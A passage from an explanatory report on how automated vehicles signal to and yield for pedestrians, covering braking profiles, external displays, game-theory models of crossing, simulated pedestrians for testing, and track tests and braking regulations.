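| Strong, then smooth | 3 m/s² for 1 s, then 0.7 m/s² | 10.8 km/h | 8.9 s |
| Smooth, then strong | 0.5 m/s² for 14 m, then 2 m/s² | 1.8 km/h | 5.5 s |

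Strong early braking gives the pedestrian more than twice as much to see in the first second as steady braking does, but delays the passengers by about 2 s. Braking that starts softly gives the pedestrian almost nothing to see, which fits Elayan and Kontar's explanation for the hesitant pedestrians in Washington, D.C.

People cross too soon when a vehicle looks as if it is yielding but is not, and a slow roll can give that impression. One signal in *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) was a car that slowed from 20 to 3 km/h in 3 s and then crept forward from 5 m away. At that speed the car takes another 6 s to arrive, and someone walking at 0.9 m/s can cross a lane in 3.9 s. If the car instead speeds up at 2 m/s², it arrives in 1.9 s, before the person has finished crossing. A vehicle that has slowed to a crawl for a pedestrian therefore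 has to stay at that speed, or stop, until the person is clear.

Braking for something other than the pedestrian is harder to avoid. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* put pedestrians beside a simulated road with a red light 34 m beyond them, so an approaching car that slowed might have been yielding or only stopping for the light. If a car is 40 m from a pedestrian at 50 km/h, it has to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop 5 m short of the pedestrian, and at 1.3 m/s² to stop at the light. After one second the yielding car is doing 40 km/h and the other 45 km/h, and people at the roadside struggle to tell apart speeds that differ by less than about 18 km/h. The car stopping for the light passes the pedestrian 2.4 s later at 34 km/h. An automated vehicle loses very little by stopping for the pedestrian here, since it has to stop for the light anyway.

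### When nobody is driving

A driverless car still slows, stops and edges forward, but pedestrians have no driver to look at. To study how they respond, researchers have hidden a driver inside a car that looks empty. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 620 publications, report that people in such trials interpret the car's movement much as they would with a visible driver. In a trial that Motamedi and colleagues describe, most pedestrians stepped out in front of the apparently empty car without hesitating, though they were more careful when it drove aggressively.

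Eye contact matters mainly when a vehicle's movement doesn't make clear whether it will yield, for instance when a car has stopped and the pedestrian is not sure why. It also reassures pedestrians that the driver has noticed them, which a stopped car alone cannot do.

### Displays on the outside of the vehicle

Designers have proposed many substitutes for the driver's face. Tran and colleagues counted 163 studies of lights, such as bars and strips; 153 of screens with text or symbols; 47 of eyes, smiles or other human features; 44 of sounds; and 37 of images projected onto the road. Far fewer designs are in use on public roads. Waymo put a dome of LEDs on its cars' roofs, at first to help riders find their car, and by 2023 the dome also showed symbols to warn of people crossing. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself, and Singapore requires a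 distinctive light for the same purpose. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the movement of the car.

Reviews broadly agree that a display should describe what the vehicle is doing ("Braking") rather than tell the pedestrian what to do ("Walk"), even though people often prefer the instruction. Everyone in view can read an instruction, including people for whom it is wrong. For example, a "Walk" sign meant for an adult at the near kerb is also visible to a child on the other side, where a different car is coming.

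People generally like external displays. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment, average trust rose from 2.97 without a display to 3.72 with one, and participants found the vehicle easier to understand. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, 80% of respondents felt safer with the display and 15% felt less safe. The share who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.5%, which is an advantage only if the vehicle then stops.

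Displays also get favourable results more often in virtual reality studies than in studies of physical prototypes, for which Tran and colleagues found mixed evidence. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* cites research that found displays useful only where there was no traffic light or marked crossing.

### Two lanes and two messages

Most experiments have one car and one pedestrian. But in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual street on which automated cars approached in two adjacent lanes, 4 s apart and at 14 km/h. Only the cars in one lane yielded. The cars in each lane had no display, a display of their state ("Driving" or "Braking"), or a display of an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

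People waited less before crossing when only the cars in the near lane had displays. The average wait was 11.7 s with no displays, 8.9 s when the near-lane cars showed "Braking" or "Driving", and 7.6 s when they showed "Walk" or "Stop". When cars in both lanes had displays, the wait grew to between 13.4 and 15.0 s, as people read two sets of messages.

The researchers counted a person as misled if that person spent less time looking at and waiting for the cars that were not yielding than was normal when the yielding cars had no display. Each figure in the table comes from 45 crossings.

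| Lane that yielded | Display on the cars that did not yield | Misled by "Walk" on the yielding cars | Misled by "Braking" on the yielding cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | None | 53% | 11% |
| Far | "Driving" | 9% | 7% |
| Far | "Stop" | 47% | 11% |
| Near | None | 42% | 16% |
| Near | "Driving" | 4% | 29% |
| Near | "Stop" | 4% | 31% |

The rows without a display on the other cars resemble a street where an automated car yields beside human-driven traffic, and in those rows "Walk" misled about half the participants. This is the multiple threat again, with a display that also tells the pedestrian to walk. "Braking" misled far fewer people in those rows, which supports the advice to describe what the vehicle is doing rather than instruct the pedestrian. But "Braking" misled more people when the near lane yielded and the far-lane cars also had displays, so wording alone does not solve the problem.

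Encounters were also closer when vehicles had displays. The average post-encroachment time in the near lane was 2.6 s without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 s with displays in one lane, and 1.2 to 1.9 s with displays in both. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a person who correctly believes that a car is stopping can safely pass closer in front of it. But participants who trusted automated vehicles or displays more had more close encounters, as did those with a professional background in transport. Participants who knew more about displays had fewer.

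### When the display is wrong

A display can fail, or it can signal a yield that the vehicle then abandons. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who have learned to trust a display will rely on it even when it is wrong. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a simulator. The car yielded from 33 or 43 m away or not at all. The display lit up 1 s before braking began for some participants and 1 s after for others. In two trials, it lit up but the car did not yield. Ye, Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that displays can prompt people to cross prematurely, even when it is unsafe.

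Pedestrians can check a yielding display against the car's motion only once braking has started. If the display lights up a second before braking starts, a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in which the display is the only evidence of yielding. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), the light on the test vehicle stayed red until the vehicle had covered 30% of its braking distance, then turned green.

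Older people could gain the most from a clear signal, but they may also be more vulnerable to a false one. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* that older people are less inclined to use new technology in some studies and more inclined to rely on it too heavily in others.

### The case for having no display

Opponents of displays argue that pedestrians already judge by the vehicle's movement, so a display adds little. They also argue that dozens of competing designs will confuse people and that a display takes attention away from the traffic. Tran and colleagues respond that people want displays, that a display can make up for movement that is hard to read, and that turn signals and brake lights were also once optional extras. They think the answer depends on the place and the person.

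The case for displays is weak for crossing errors. Someone who steps out while reading a phone message does not see the display, and a child behind a parked van cannot see it. Tran and colleagues found only four studies that dealt with distraction, against 424 that dealt with pedestrians. A display can help a careful person who is unsure, and it can shorten a stand-off, but a vehicle should not brake later or less visibly because it has one. The safest display is probably a light that comes on only after the vehicle has begun a stop it can complete, with no signal for not yielding. The 2024 review of virtual-reality studies likewise repeats a recommendation to signal only when it is safe to cross, because people misread a message that the vehicle will not yield more often than a message that it will.

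### Exploiting a vehicle that always yields

If pedestrians learn that automated vehicles always yield, they may no longer wait for gaps in traffic before crossing. Game theorists describe this problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

Suppose a pedestrian and a vehicle would reach the same spot together, and whoever gives way loses 4 s. If neither gives way, they collide, which the pedestrian counts as a loss of C seconds, meaning the time they would give up to avoid it. If the vehicle refuses to yield with probability p, then

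expected loss from going = p × C

loss from waiting = 4 s

Waiting is better whenever p is greater than 4/C. For someone who would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid being hit, a refusal rate above four in a million is enough to make waiting better. If p is zero, pedestrians never have a reason to wait, so a vehicle that always yields could hardly move on a busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

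*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a version of the game of chicken played in many small turns. On each turn, both sides choose to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that the vehicle won't yield.

No responsible designer can build in a small chance of running someone over. Soni and Fox suggest that a milder penalty could replace the collision, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming very close. According to the formula, if a close pass feels as bad as losing 20 s, the vehicle would have to go without yielding more than one time in five, and each time it did, a pedestrian who stumbled would have less room. The penalty also deters only people who are watching the vehicle and deciding whether to cross, not those who have not looked.

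### Twenty-seven people and a very slow vehicle

Soni and Fox tried their model with a real vehicle, which carried a passenger and moved at no more than 0.2 m/s. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings. To match the vehicle's pace, they had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly a third of normal walking speed or less. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and vehicle would have collided at their current speeds. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%.

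The 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the procedure pushed the result towards an even split. To produce as many contests as possible, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and farther away after each one the pedestrian lost.

A deeper problem was that the safety arrangements changed how some pedestrians behaved. The experimenter sat in the vehicle holding a switch that cut the motors on release, and used it for three emergency stops. All three times, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been testing the person with the switch, and that they would have been less aggressive if nobody had been holding it. These encounters therefore show, on a small scale, pedestrians exploiting a human who was certain to stop.

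The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when it treated a collision as no worse than losing 3 s, whereas the vehicle's software assumed 100 s. People would give up far more time to avoid a real car, but the participants faced a very slow machine that they knew would not be allowed to hurt them. The experiment shows that people become more likely to give way as the distance shrinks, as the model predicts, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they would take advantage of a robotaxi.

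Other evidence is mixed on whether pedestrians exploit automated vehicles' yielding. Motamedi and colleagues review studies in which people expected driverless vehicles always to stop, and one that linked that belief to riskier crossing. An observational study in the same review found that people behaved no differently around driverless and ordinary vehicles. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), people waited longer when some or all of the traffic was automated, perhaps because automated vehicles were unfamiliar. That caution should fade as people get used to them, and a lamp that marks a car as automated would make it easier to pick out the cars that always yield.

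The negotiation can be modelled without a threat. The model in *An Interaction Game for Prediction of Road Users’ Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Ezzati Amini, 2022) lets each road user continue, slow down or swerve to either side, and scores each option for safety, lost energy and the surrounding traffic. A vehicle can use such a model to predict how a person will resolve the conflict and still brake unconditionally.

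### Trust and habit in front of truck platoons

How people cross also depends on their personal characteristics. Ye, Che and colleagues showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked when they would cross. On average, participants let about five gaps pass and accepted one of 5.35 s.

The gap people accepted depended most on how risky the crossing seemed to them. Those who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps, and those who were considerate to other road users waited for longer ones. People who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk, as did people who often made crossing errors or behaved aggressively. Nobody had to walk in front of a truck, so the 5.35 s is the gap people said they would accept, and they might accept a longer or shorter one on a real road.

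Yielding is a bigger burden for a convoy than for a single truck, because every truck behind has to stop when the first one does. The gaps between the trucks are also too short for anyone to cross. Driving 10 m apart can save 10 to 15% of fuel, but at 30 km/h it leaves only 1.2 s between trucks, whereas a 5.35 s gap at that speed is 45 m long. Where people cross, a convoy has to either stop as a whole or spread out.

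### Warning people who cannot hear

A warning might prompt people who haven't noticed a vehicle to correct their error. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (Del Re, Certad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a university campus in Linz, Austria. Ten people walked between signs while answering trivia questions on a phone, sometimes while listening to music on headphones. A small robot drove back and forth across their route on a fixed line, like a tram. When someone came close to the line ahead of the robot, the robot sounded a signal, the phone showed a warning, or both. Some people randomly got no warning.

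People stopped for the robot in 18% of the encounters with a warning and 3% of those without. When they crossed in front of it instead, the average post-encroachment time was 3.4 s with a warning and 3.0 s without. This overall difference could easily be chance, and it was statistically significant only when people wore headphones. The researchers suspect that everyone else could already hear the robot's motors.

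These percentages leave out the encounters in which people wore headphones and the robot's sound was the only warning, because participants said afterwards that they could not reliably hear it. Pedestrians listening to music can have the same problem with a tram bell or a car horn. Participants did notice the phone warnings, but on a real street pedestrians would need to have the right app running. A vehicle can sound its horn at someone who has not noticed it, but it still has to brake as if the person cannot hear the horn.

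### When to insist, when to give way, and what to do when someone hesitates

An automated vehicle can reasonably go first where it has priority and the pedestrian is standing still at the kerb, for example at a green light. It should keep a steady speed that suits the risk of someone stepping out, and should not speed up to discourage people from crossing. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* reports that some human drivers speed up for this reason, and also describes pedestrians who seem to be waiting and then suddenly start to cross.

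The vehicle should give way to anyone already in the road, regardless of who has priority, and to anyone waiting at a marked crossing. It can keep traffic moving by letting some people elsewhere wait at the kerb, without threatening them. When it yields, it should brake early, and firmly enough for pedestrians to notice.

On a road with several lanes, the vehicle should also stop well back from the crossing. Suppose a pedestrian's head is half a metre short of the outer side of the stopped vehicle, and another car is approaching 1.5 m beyond that side. If the vehicle has stopped 2 m from the pedestrian's path, the pedestrian and the approaching driver can see each other from only 8 m away. If it has stopped 5 m from the path, they can see each other from 20 m away, which is enough for a driver at 30 km/h with a response time of 1.5 s to stop.

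A person who steps forward and then pauses may be unsure whether the vehicle is yielding. Rolling on slowly prolongs that doubt, so the vehicle should brake visibly to a full stop. In the video experiments people took up to 1.5 s to decide, so someone still standing at the kerb after about 4 s probably does not want to cross yet. The vehicle can then move off at walking pace, because at 5 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s and moderate braking, it can stop again within a metre if the person changes their mind. If someone has stopped in the lane itself, perhaps to pick up a dropped bag, the vehicle should stay where it is until they are out of its path, however long that takes.

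## Testing the vehicle against pedestrians who err

Engineers stage crossing errors with simulated pedestrians on a computer and dummies on a test track, because the errors that lead to collisions are too rare and too dangerous to wait for on the road.

### From an error to a test

A test programme usually follows these steps:

1. Engineers choose an error and turn it into a scene. "A child comes out between parked cars" might become a figure 1.1 m tall that runs at 3 m/s from behind a van parked 1.5 m from the vehicle's path.
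2. They decide what to vary, such as the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the light and the moment when the pedestrian steps out.
3. They run every combination in simulation.
4. They repeat some combinations on a track, with the real vehicle and a dummy, to check that the sensors and brakes work as the simulation predicted. The cases that the vehicle only just passed are the most useful to repeat.
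5. They compare the results with a standard that they set beforehand.

Testing ten kinds of error at five vehicle speeds, three pedestrian speeds and nine moments of stepping out, by day and by night, would take 2,700 runs, or 450 hours on a track at ten minutes a run. Simulation is faster. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recorded camera and lidar data. The simulator takes a little over two minutes on one graphics card to simulate 12 s of driving, so 2,700 runs of that length would take about four days.

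The time at which the pedestrian steps out needs to be varied in the smallest increments, because a change of about a second can take a vehicle from having no chance of stopping to stopping easily. The table shows two vehicles that approach at 40 km/h and brake at 7 m/s². The pedestrian steps straight into the vehicle's path and stays there.

| Time gap when the pedestrian steps out | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1 s |
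|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Hits at 40 km/h | Hits at 40 km/h |
| 1.0 s | Hits at 24 km/h | Hits at 40 km/h |
| 1.5 s | Stops 2.3 m short | Hits at 24 km/h |
| 2.0 s | Stops 7.8 m short | Stops 2.3 m short |

Testers can distinguish a good vehicle from a bad one when the pedestrian steps out 1 or 1.5 s ahead of it, but not at 0.5 s. If a vehicle hits someone who stepped out 2 s ahead, it probably did not detect the person or did not treat them as a danger. Slow braking is an unlikely cause.

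A fair standard would require no contact wherever a reference driver, such as Waymo's NIEON, would have stopped, and at shorter gaps an impact speed no higher than the reference driver's. Requiring no contact in every run would fail both vehicles at 0.5 s for a collision that no braking could prevent. The reference driver needs its own approach speed, not the tested vehicle's, or the vehicle would not be penalised for arriving too fast. The programme also needs runs in which the person stays at the kerb, because a vehicle that braked hard for everyone near the road would pass every crossing test.

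### Why the simulated person matters

In simulation, the pedestrian is a program, and its behaviour can determine the result. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, includes a standard pedestrian called the AI walker. The tester sets its destination and top speed. It follows a path there and makes simple movements to avoid things close to it, but it does not judge gaps in traffic or predict where a car will be.

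Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle*, compared the AI walker with COMMOTIONS, a pedestrian model that has imperfect perception and varies between simulated individuals. A car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared 2 m from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away. The researchers tested each pedestrian model with CARLA's simple built-in driving program and with Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, running 20 simulations at each time gap.

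The human-like pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs when the car started 6 s away and in nearly all when it started 18 s away, and neither driving system hit it. The AI walker's choices showed no clear trend across starting times. With the built-in driving program, the AI walker often went first even at 6 s, and the car then braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than 80% of runs, compared with under 20% for the human-like pedestrian. Cars hit the AI walker several times, mostly when the car started 10 to 14 s away. A team that tested only against the AI walker might blame its vehicle for collisions that a real person would have avoided by waiting.

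The human-like pedestrian may be too cautious, though. It takes about 1.4 s to walk the 2 m to the kerb, so a car 6 s away leaves a gap of about 4.6 s when it gets there. If the odds from the Leeds gap experiment also hold for a car this slow, more than 40% of young adults would accept that gap. The human-like pedestrian crossed in two of 20 runs (10%), so its true crossing rate could be a few points lower or three times as high.

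Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian, which chooses again every 0.3 s, also did better than the AI walker. Across light, medium and heavy traffic combined, cars hit it in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts to cross and hit the AI walker in 23.3% of 2,000 attempts. Both figures are far above real rates, partly because the researchers had set the cars not to yield to pedestrians.

### A pedestrian that learns to cross

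Wang and colleagues trained their pedestrian by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Each decision goes through the following steps:

1. **Seeing.** The pedestrian sees only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away. The model adds random error to the angle from which it works out each vehicle's distance, so the distance error is about four times as large for a car twice as far away.
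2. **Estimating.** A Kalman filter, a standard way of smoothing noisy measurements, turns these distances into estimates of each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration.
3. **Choosing.** Using these estimates, the distance left to cross and the time elapsed, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s.
4. **Moving.** The legs carry out a change of action after a random delay that averages 0.35 s and has a standard deviation of 0.15 s.
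5. **Scoring.** The pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far side and loses 120 if a vehicle hits it. It loses 0.2 points for each second that passes and 3 for coming within 3 m of a vehicle. It pays a small cost for running or stepping back and earns up to 5 points for progress.

The points determine how much risk the pedestrian takes. The training also discounts future rewards by 1% per step. If a step is one 0.3 s decision, a 10 s wait takes about 11 points off the value of arriving, on top of the 2 points for elapsed time. Being hit instead of arriving lowers the score by 160 points. The pedestrian therefore scores higher on average by accepting up to about an 8% chance of being hit to save 10 s. Real people would not knowingly take such a risk, and this incentive probably helps to explain the 7.5% collision rate.

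Ning and colleagues filmed 25,436 adults in Changsha, and none were hit. At the model's collision rate of 7.5%, about 1,900 would have been. The comparison is unfair to the model because real drivers yield and the simulated ones did not, but users still cannot treat its collision rate as a forecast.

Wang and colleagues checked the pedestrian against ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in people, and its behaviour generally changed in the same direction as people's does. Each step up in traffic density, from low to medium to high, multiplied the odds that it would hesitate at the kerb by 11.7 and the odds that it would turn back after setting off by 2.8. After waiting long enough, it also accepted gaps of a size it had first refused. The evidence that it ran more in denser traffic was weak, since each step multiplied the odds by only 1.1, which was not significant at the 5% level.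 The pedestrian mostly matches people only in the direction of these changes. For instance, its starting times in front of yielding cars differ from those of the people in the original experiment.

The model also transfers fairly well to new places. Its collision rate rose from 7.5% to 9.5% on a map it had not trained on, then fell to 8.2% after further training there.

The model reproduces only some crossing errors. Its simulated pedestrian can misjudge a gap, because its eyesight is poor, and can change its mind halfway. But it always pays attention, so it cannot represent someone who steps out while reading a phone. It cannot see traffic signals, so it cannot decide to cross against a red light. It also does not cross in a group, reason about what a parked van might hide, or vary with age. Testers have to write the missing errors into the scene.

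### Searching for risky but plausible crossings

Most simulated crossings are uneventful, so testers look for the few that come close to a collision. One method is to train a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. Wang, Dogar and colleagues describe a "suicidal pedestrian" from earlier research that learns to get hit, and a simulated jaywalker that follows hand-written rules and can dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. Testing against such pedestrians reveals a vehicle's weaknesses quickly, but the vehicle may fail only in response to behaviour that no real person would show.

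Wang, Dogar and colleagues instead searched among plausible pedestrians, drawing 100 simulated individuals from the human-like model. For each individual, they looked for the starting time gap between 6 and 18 s that led to the lowest post-encroachment time (PET). They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next gap to try using a statistical model of the results so far, and allowed 60 tries per individual. Eight of the 100 individuals had a crossing with a PET below 1.5 s. These crossings mostly began with gaps of 6 to 10 s, but the same person did not always cross so closely at those gaps.

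They then used the risky cases to adjust the built-in driving program. They varied one setting, the distance at which the car begins an emergency stop, and looked for the value that lost the least time while keeping every PET at 1.5 s or more and all braking within 2.5 m/s². They did this separately for the eight risky cases, eight randomly chosen human-like cases and eight encounters with the jaywalker. Finally, they ran each version of the car against the same 100 human-like pedestrians.

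| Cases used to adjust the car | Average PET | Lowest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Adjusting the car on random cases gave the smoothest driving but left some crossings below the 1.5 s limit. Adjusting it on the risky cases eliminated those crossings with little loss of comfort. Adjusting it on the jaywalker also eliminated them, but made the car brake too early and too often.

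The experiment is biased towards the risky cases, because the researchers drew them from the same 100 individuals they used for the final comparison. Testing on new individuals would be fairer. The jaywalker-trained car counts as over-cautious only if the human-like pedestrian represents real people well. Its extra delay was small, about a fifth of a second per encounter compared with the other two adjusted versions, and many designers would accept that for protection against people who do dash out.

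The braking limit also excludes the most dangerous errors. At 2.5 m/s², a car needs 13.9 m to stop from 30 km/h. It covers that distance in 1.7 s at its original speed, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out closer than that, even if it brakes instantly. The limit makes sense for a person in plain view at a zebra crossing, but a child who runs out from behind a van 1 s ahead calls for an emergency stop. A test that counted hard braking as a failure would fail a car for responding correctly.

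### Four driving models at a staged crossing

Li and colleagues used their rebuilt streets to test UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion, four published research models that turn sensor data directly into a driving path. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, or a rider at 4 m/s, entered the vehicle's lane at one of nine time gaps, when the vehicle was between 0.5 and 6 s away.

UniAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion collided only at the two shortest gaps. VAD hit half of the pedestrians who entered 2 s ahead and some who entered as much as 4 s ahead.

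We can learn little about the models from the collisions at 0.5 s. The simulated car can brake at 8 m/s² and updates its plan every 0.25 s. Even if it started braking after 0.25 s, it could not stop within a 0.5 s gap from above 14 km/h. VAD's collisions at 2 s are more serious, because the car could have stopped from more than 80 km/h even with a response time of 0.5 s.

A pass at a long gap is also weak evidence that the vehicle responds to pedestrians. If the 1.73 m wide car stays in the middle of a 3.5 m lane at a steady speed, a pedestrian who enters the lane more than about 2 s ahead of it will have left its path before it arrives, so a car that never detected the pedestrian would also pass. For a rider, the limit is less than 1.5 s. To test whether a vehicle responds at longer gaps, testers need a pedestrian who walks more slowly or stops in the lane.

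The samples were very small. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, and only on streets where the model drove safely when nobody crossed. That left four of the eight candidate streets each for UniAD and VAD, three for TransFuser and two for GaussianFusion, only one of them with a rider. VAD's rate of one half comes from four of eight people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. GaussianFusion had three runs at each gap, so having no collisions at one gap would not be surprising even if it hit people half the time.

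The simulated images may also have contributed to the collisions by making pedestrians harder to detect. On a detection score where 1 is perfect, UniAD scored 0.345 for pedestrians in real images and 0.137 in AETHER's images of the same scenes. VAD's score fell from 0.198 to 0.121. The simulated images would not explain why VAD did so much worse than UniAD, whose score fell further.

The type of simulated pedestrian made little difference. Across all models and gaps, collision rates with pedestrians were 20% when the pedestrian could react to the car and 16% when it followed a script. The corresponding rates for riders were 7% and 14%.

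Li and colleagues' reacting pedestrian normally decides for itself when to step out. They fitted its decisions to 1,138 cases in which real people had stepped into the road in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. For someone who has just stopped at the kerb by a marked crosswalk, with a car approaching that is not yielding, the rate of stepping out per second is

λ = e^(−1.468 + 0.197 × time gap)

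With a gap of 4 s, λ is 0.51 and the chance of stepping out within the next second is 1 − e^(−0.51), or 40%. With a gap of 8 s, the chance is 67%. The chance rises surprisingly little with the gap, probably because the data exclude people who refused a short gap and never crossed.

This pedestrian also never steps out less than 2 s ahead of a car that is not yielding, because nobody did so in the 92 recorded moments with such a short gap. On its own, it would therefore never make the errors that a vehicle most needs to handle. The staged tests can include those errors because the researchers set when it steps out.

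### Track tests and legal requirements

On a track, a motorised platform pulls a soft dummy across the road. Testers time the dummy's crossing so that the car would hit it at a chosen point on the bumper if the car did not brake. This way, a car that does not respond cannot pass by luck.

| Test | Pedestrian | Vehicle speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, a European consumer safety rating | Adult walking out at 5 km/h or running out at 8 km/h; child coming out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Day, and night for adults |
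| FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) | The same kinds of crossing; also an adult standing in the lane or walking along it | Up to 60 km/h for a crossing adult, 50 km/h for the hidden child and 65 km/h for someone walking along the lane | Day; some scenarios also in the dark, with low and high beams |
| UN Regulation 152, for AEB | Child crossing in plain view at 5 km/h | 20 to 60 km/h | Day |
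| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | Person crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | Conditions in which the system is designed to work |

FMVSS 127 allows no contact with the dummy, while Regulation 152 allows some impact in its faster runs if the car has slowed enough, and Euro NCAP gives partial credit for slowing. FMVSS 127 also checks for needless braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars.

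The European Union has required pedestrian AEB on all new cars since July 2026. The US standard, FMVSS 127, became final in 2024, and the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records a correction that November to an error in the hidden-pedestrian test. Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, and the public has 60 days after its publication to comment.

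NHTSA justifies the delay with early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. That fits the uneven results IIHS found at night, although AAA's tests show considerable progress since 2019. The agency is also asking for evidence on false alarms. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the standard requires systems to intervene for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said the delay was unnecessary and hard to understand when the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

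The US government's new-car rating was due to include pedestrian AEB from model year 2026, but NHTSA (2025) postponed the change by a year.

These rules test a braking system, but an automated vehicle has to do much more than brake. Regulation 157 covers automated driving, but only on roads closed to pedestrians, so its crossing test represents a rare event, such as a driver who has left a broken-down car. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which relies less on fixed tests. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Inspectors would audit how the company manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and receive reports of incidents after it goes on sale.

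### What a pass cannot show

Passing a track test does not show that a vehicle can handle a pedestrian who hesitates, because the test dummy moves in a straight line at a steady speed and does not respond to the car. A real pedestrian may take one step and pause, stop when the car brakes, step back into the path the car has chosen, or wait for the car to go first. Simulated pedestrians that react to the car can test how it handles hesitation, if their hesitation resembles that of real people.

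The dummy child also moves at only 5 km/h, an adult's walking pace. A vehicle that can stop for it may be unable, at any speed, to stop in time for a child who runs out at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h).

Small changes in the scene can make a car fail a test it would otherwise pass. In the IIHS tests, two cars did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A manufacturer that knows the dummy's size, clothing and speed in advance can tune its system to them. Testers can make this harder by changing these details at random and keeping some scenes secret.

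A small number of runs without a collision rules out only frequent failures. If a vehicle completes 60 runs of a scenario without a collision, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a collision, which is practical only in simulation. The result would apply only to the simulated scenario, and it would not show how often the scenario happens on real streets.

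An aggressive simulated pedestrian can step out so late that no driver could stop, and counting those collisions would make every vehicle look dangerous. A collision should count against the vehicle if the reference driver would have avoided it in the same scene, even if that required slowing down beforehand because of the parked cars.

Engineers can test for such caution directly by running the scene without a pedestrian. They could drive the vehicle past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time, then past the same queue on a Sunday, and compare its speeds. If the speeds are the same, the vehicle has not allowed for the likelihood of children at drop-off time. A test that starts when the dummy moves would not reveal this failure.

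## Judging the record on the road

Track tests and simulations show how a vehicle responds to pedestrian errors that engineers chose. To find out whether it handles real pedestrians better than other vehicles do, researchers compare how many pedestrians each hits over the same distance. Nobody records the errors that end harmlessly, so researchers have to use crashes alone to infer how well a vehicle responds.

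### Automatic braking in human-driven cars

AEB has a long record because millions of ordinary cars have it. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars of the same model with and without the system, using nearly 1,500 police-reported US crashes. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused an injury. The analysis controlled for headlights and drivers' age and sex. But people who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, which would inflate its apparent effect.

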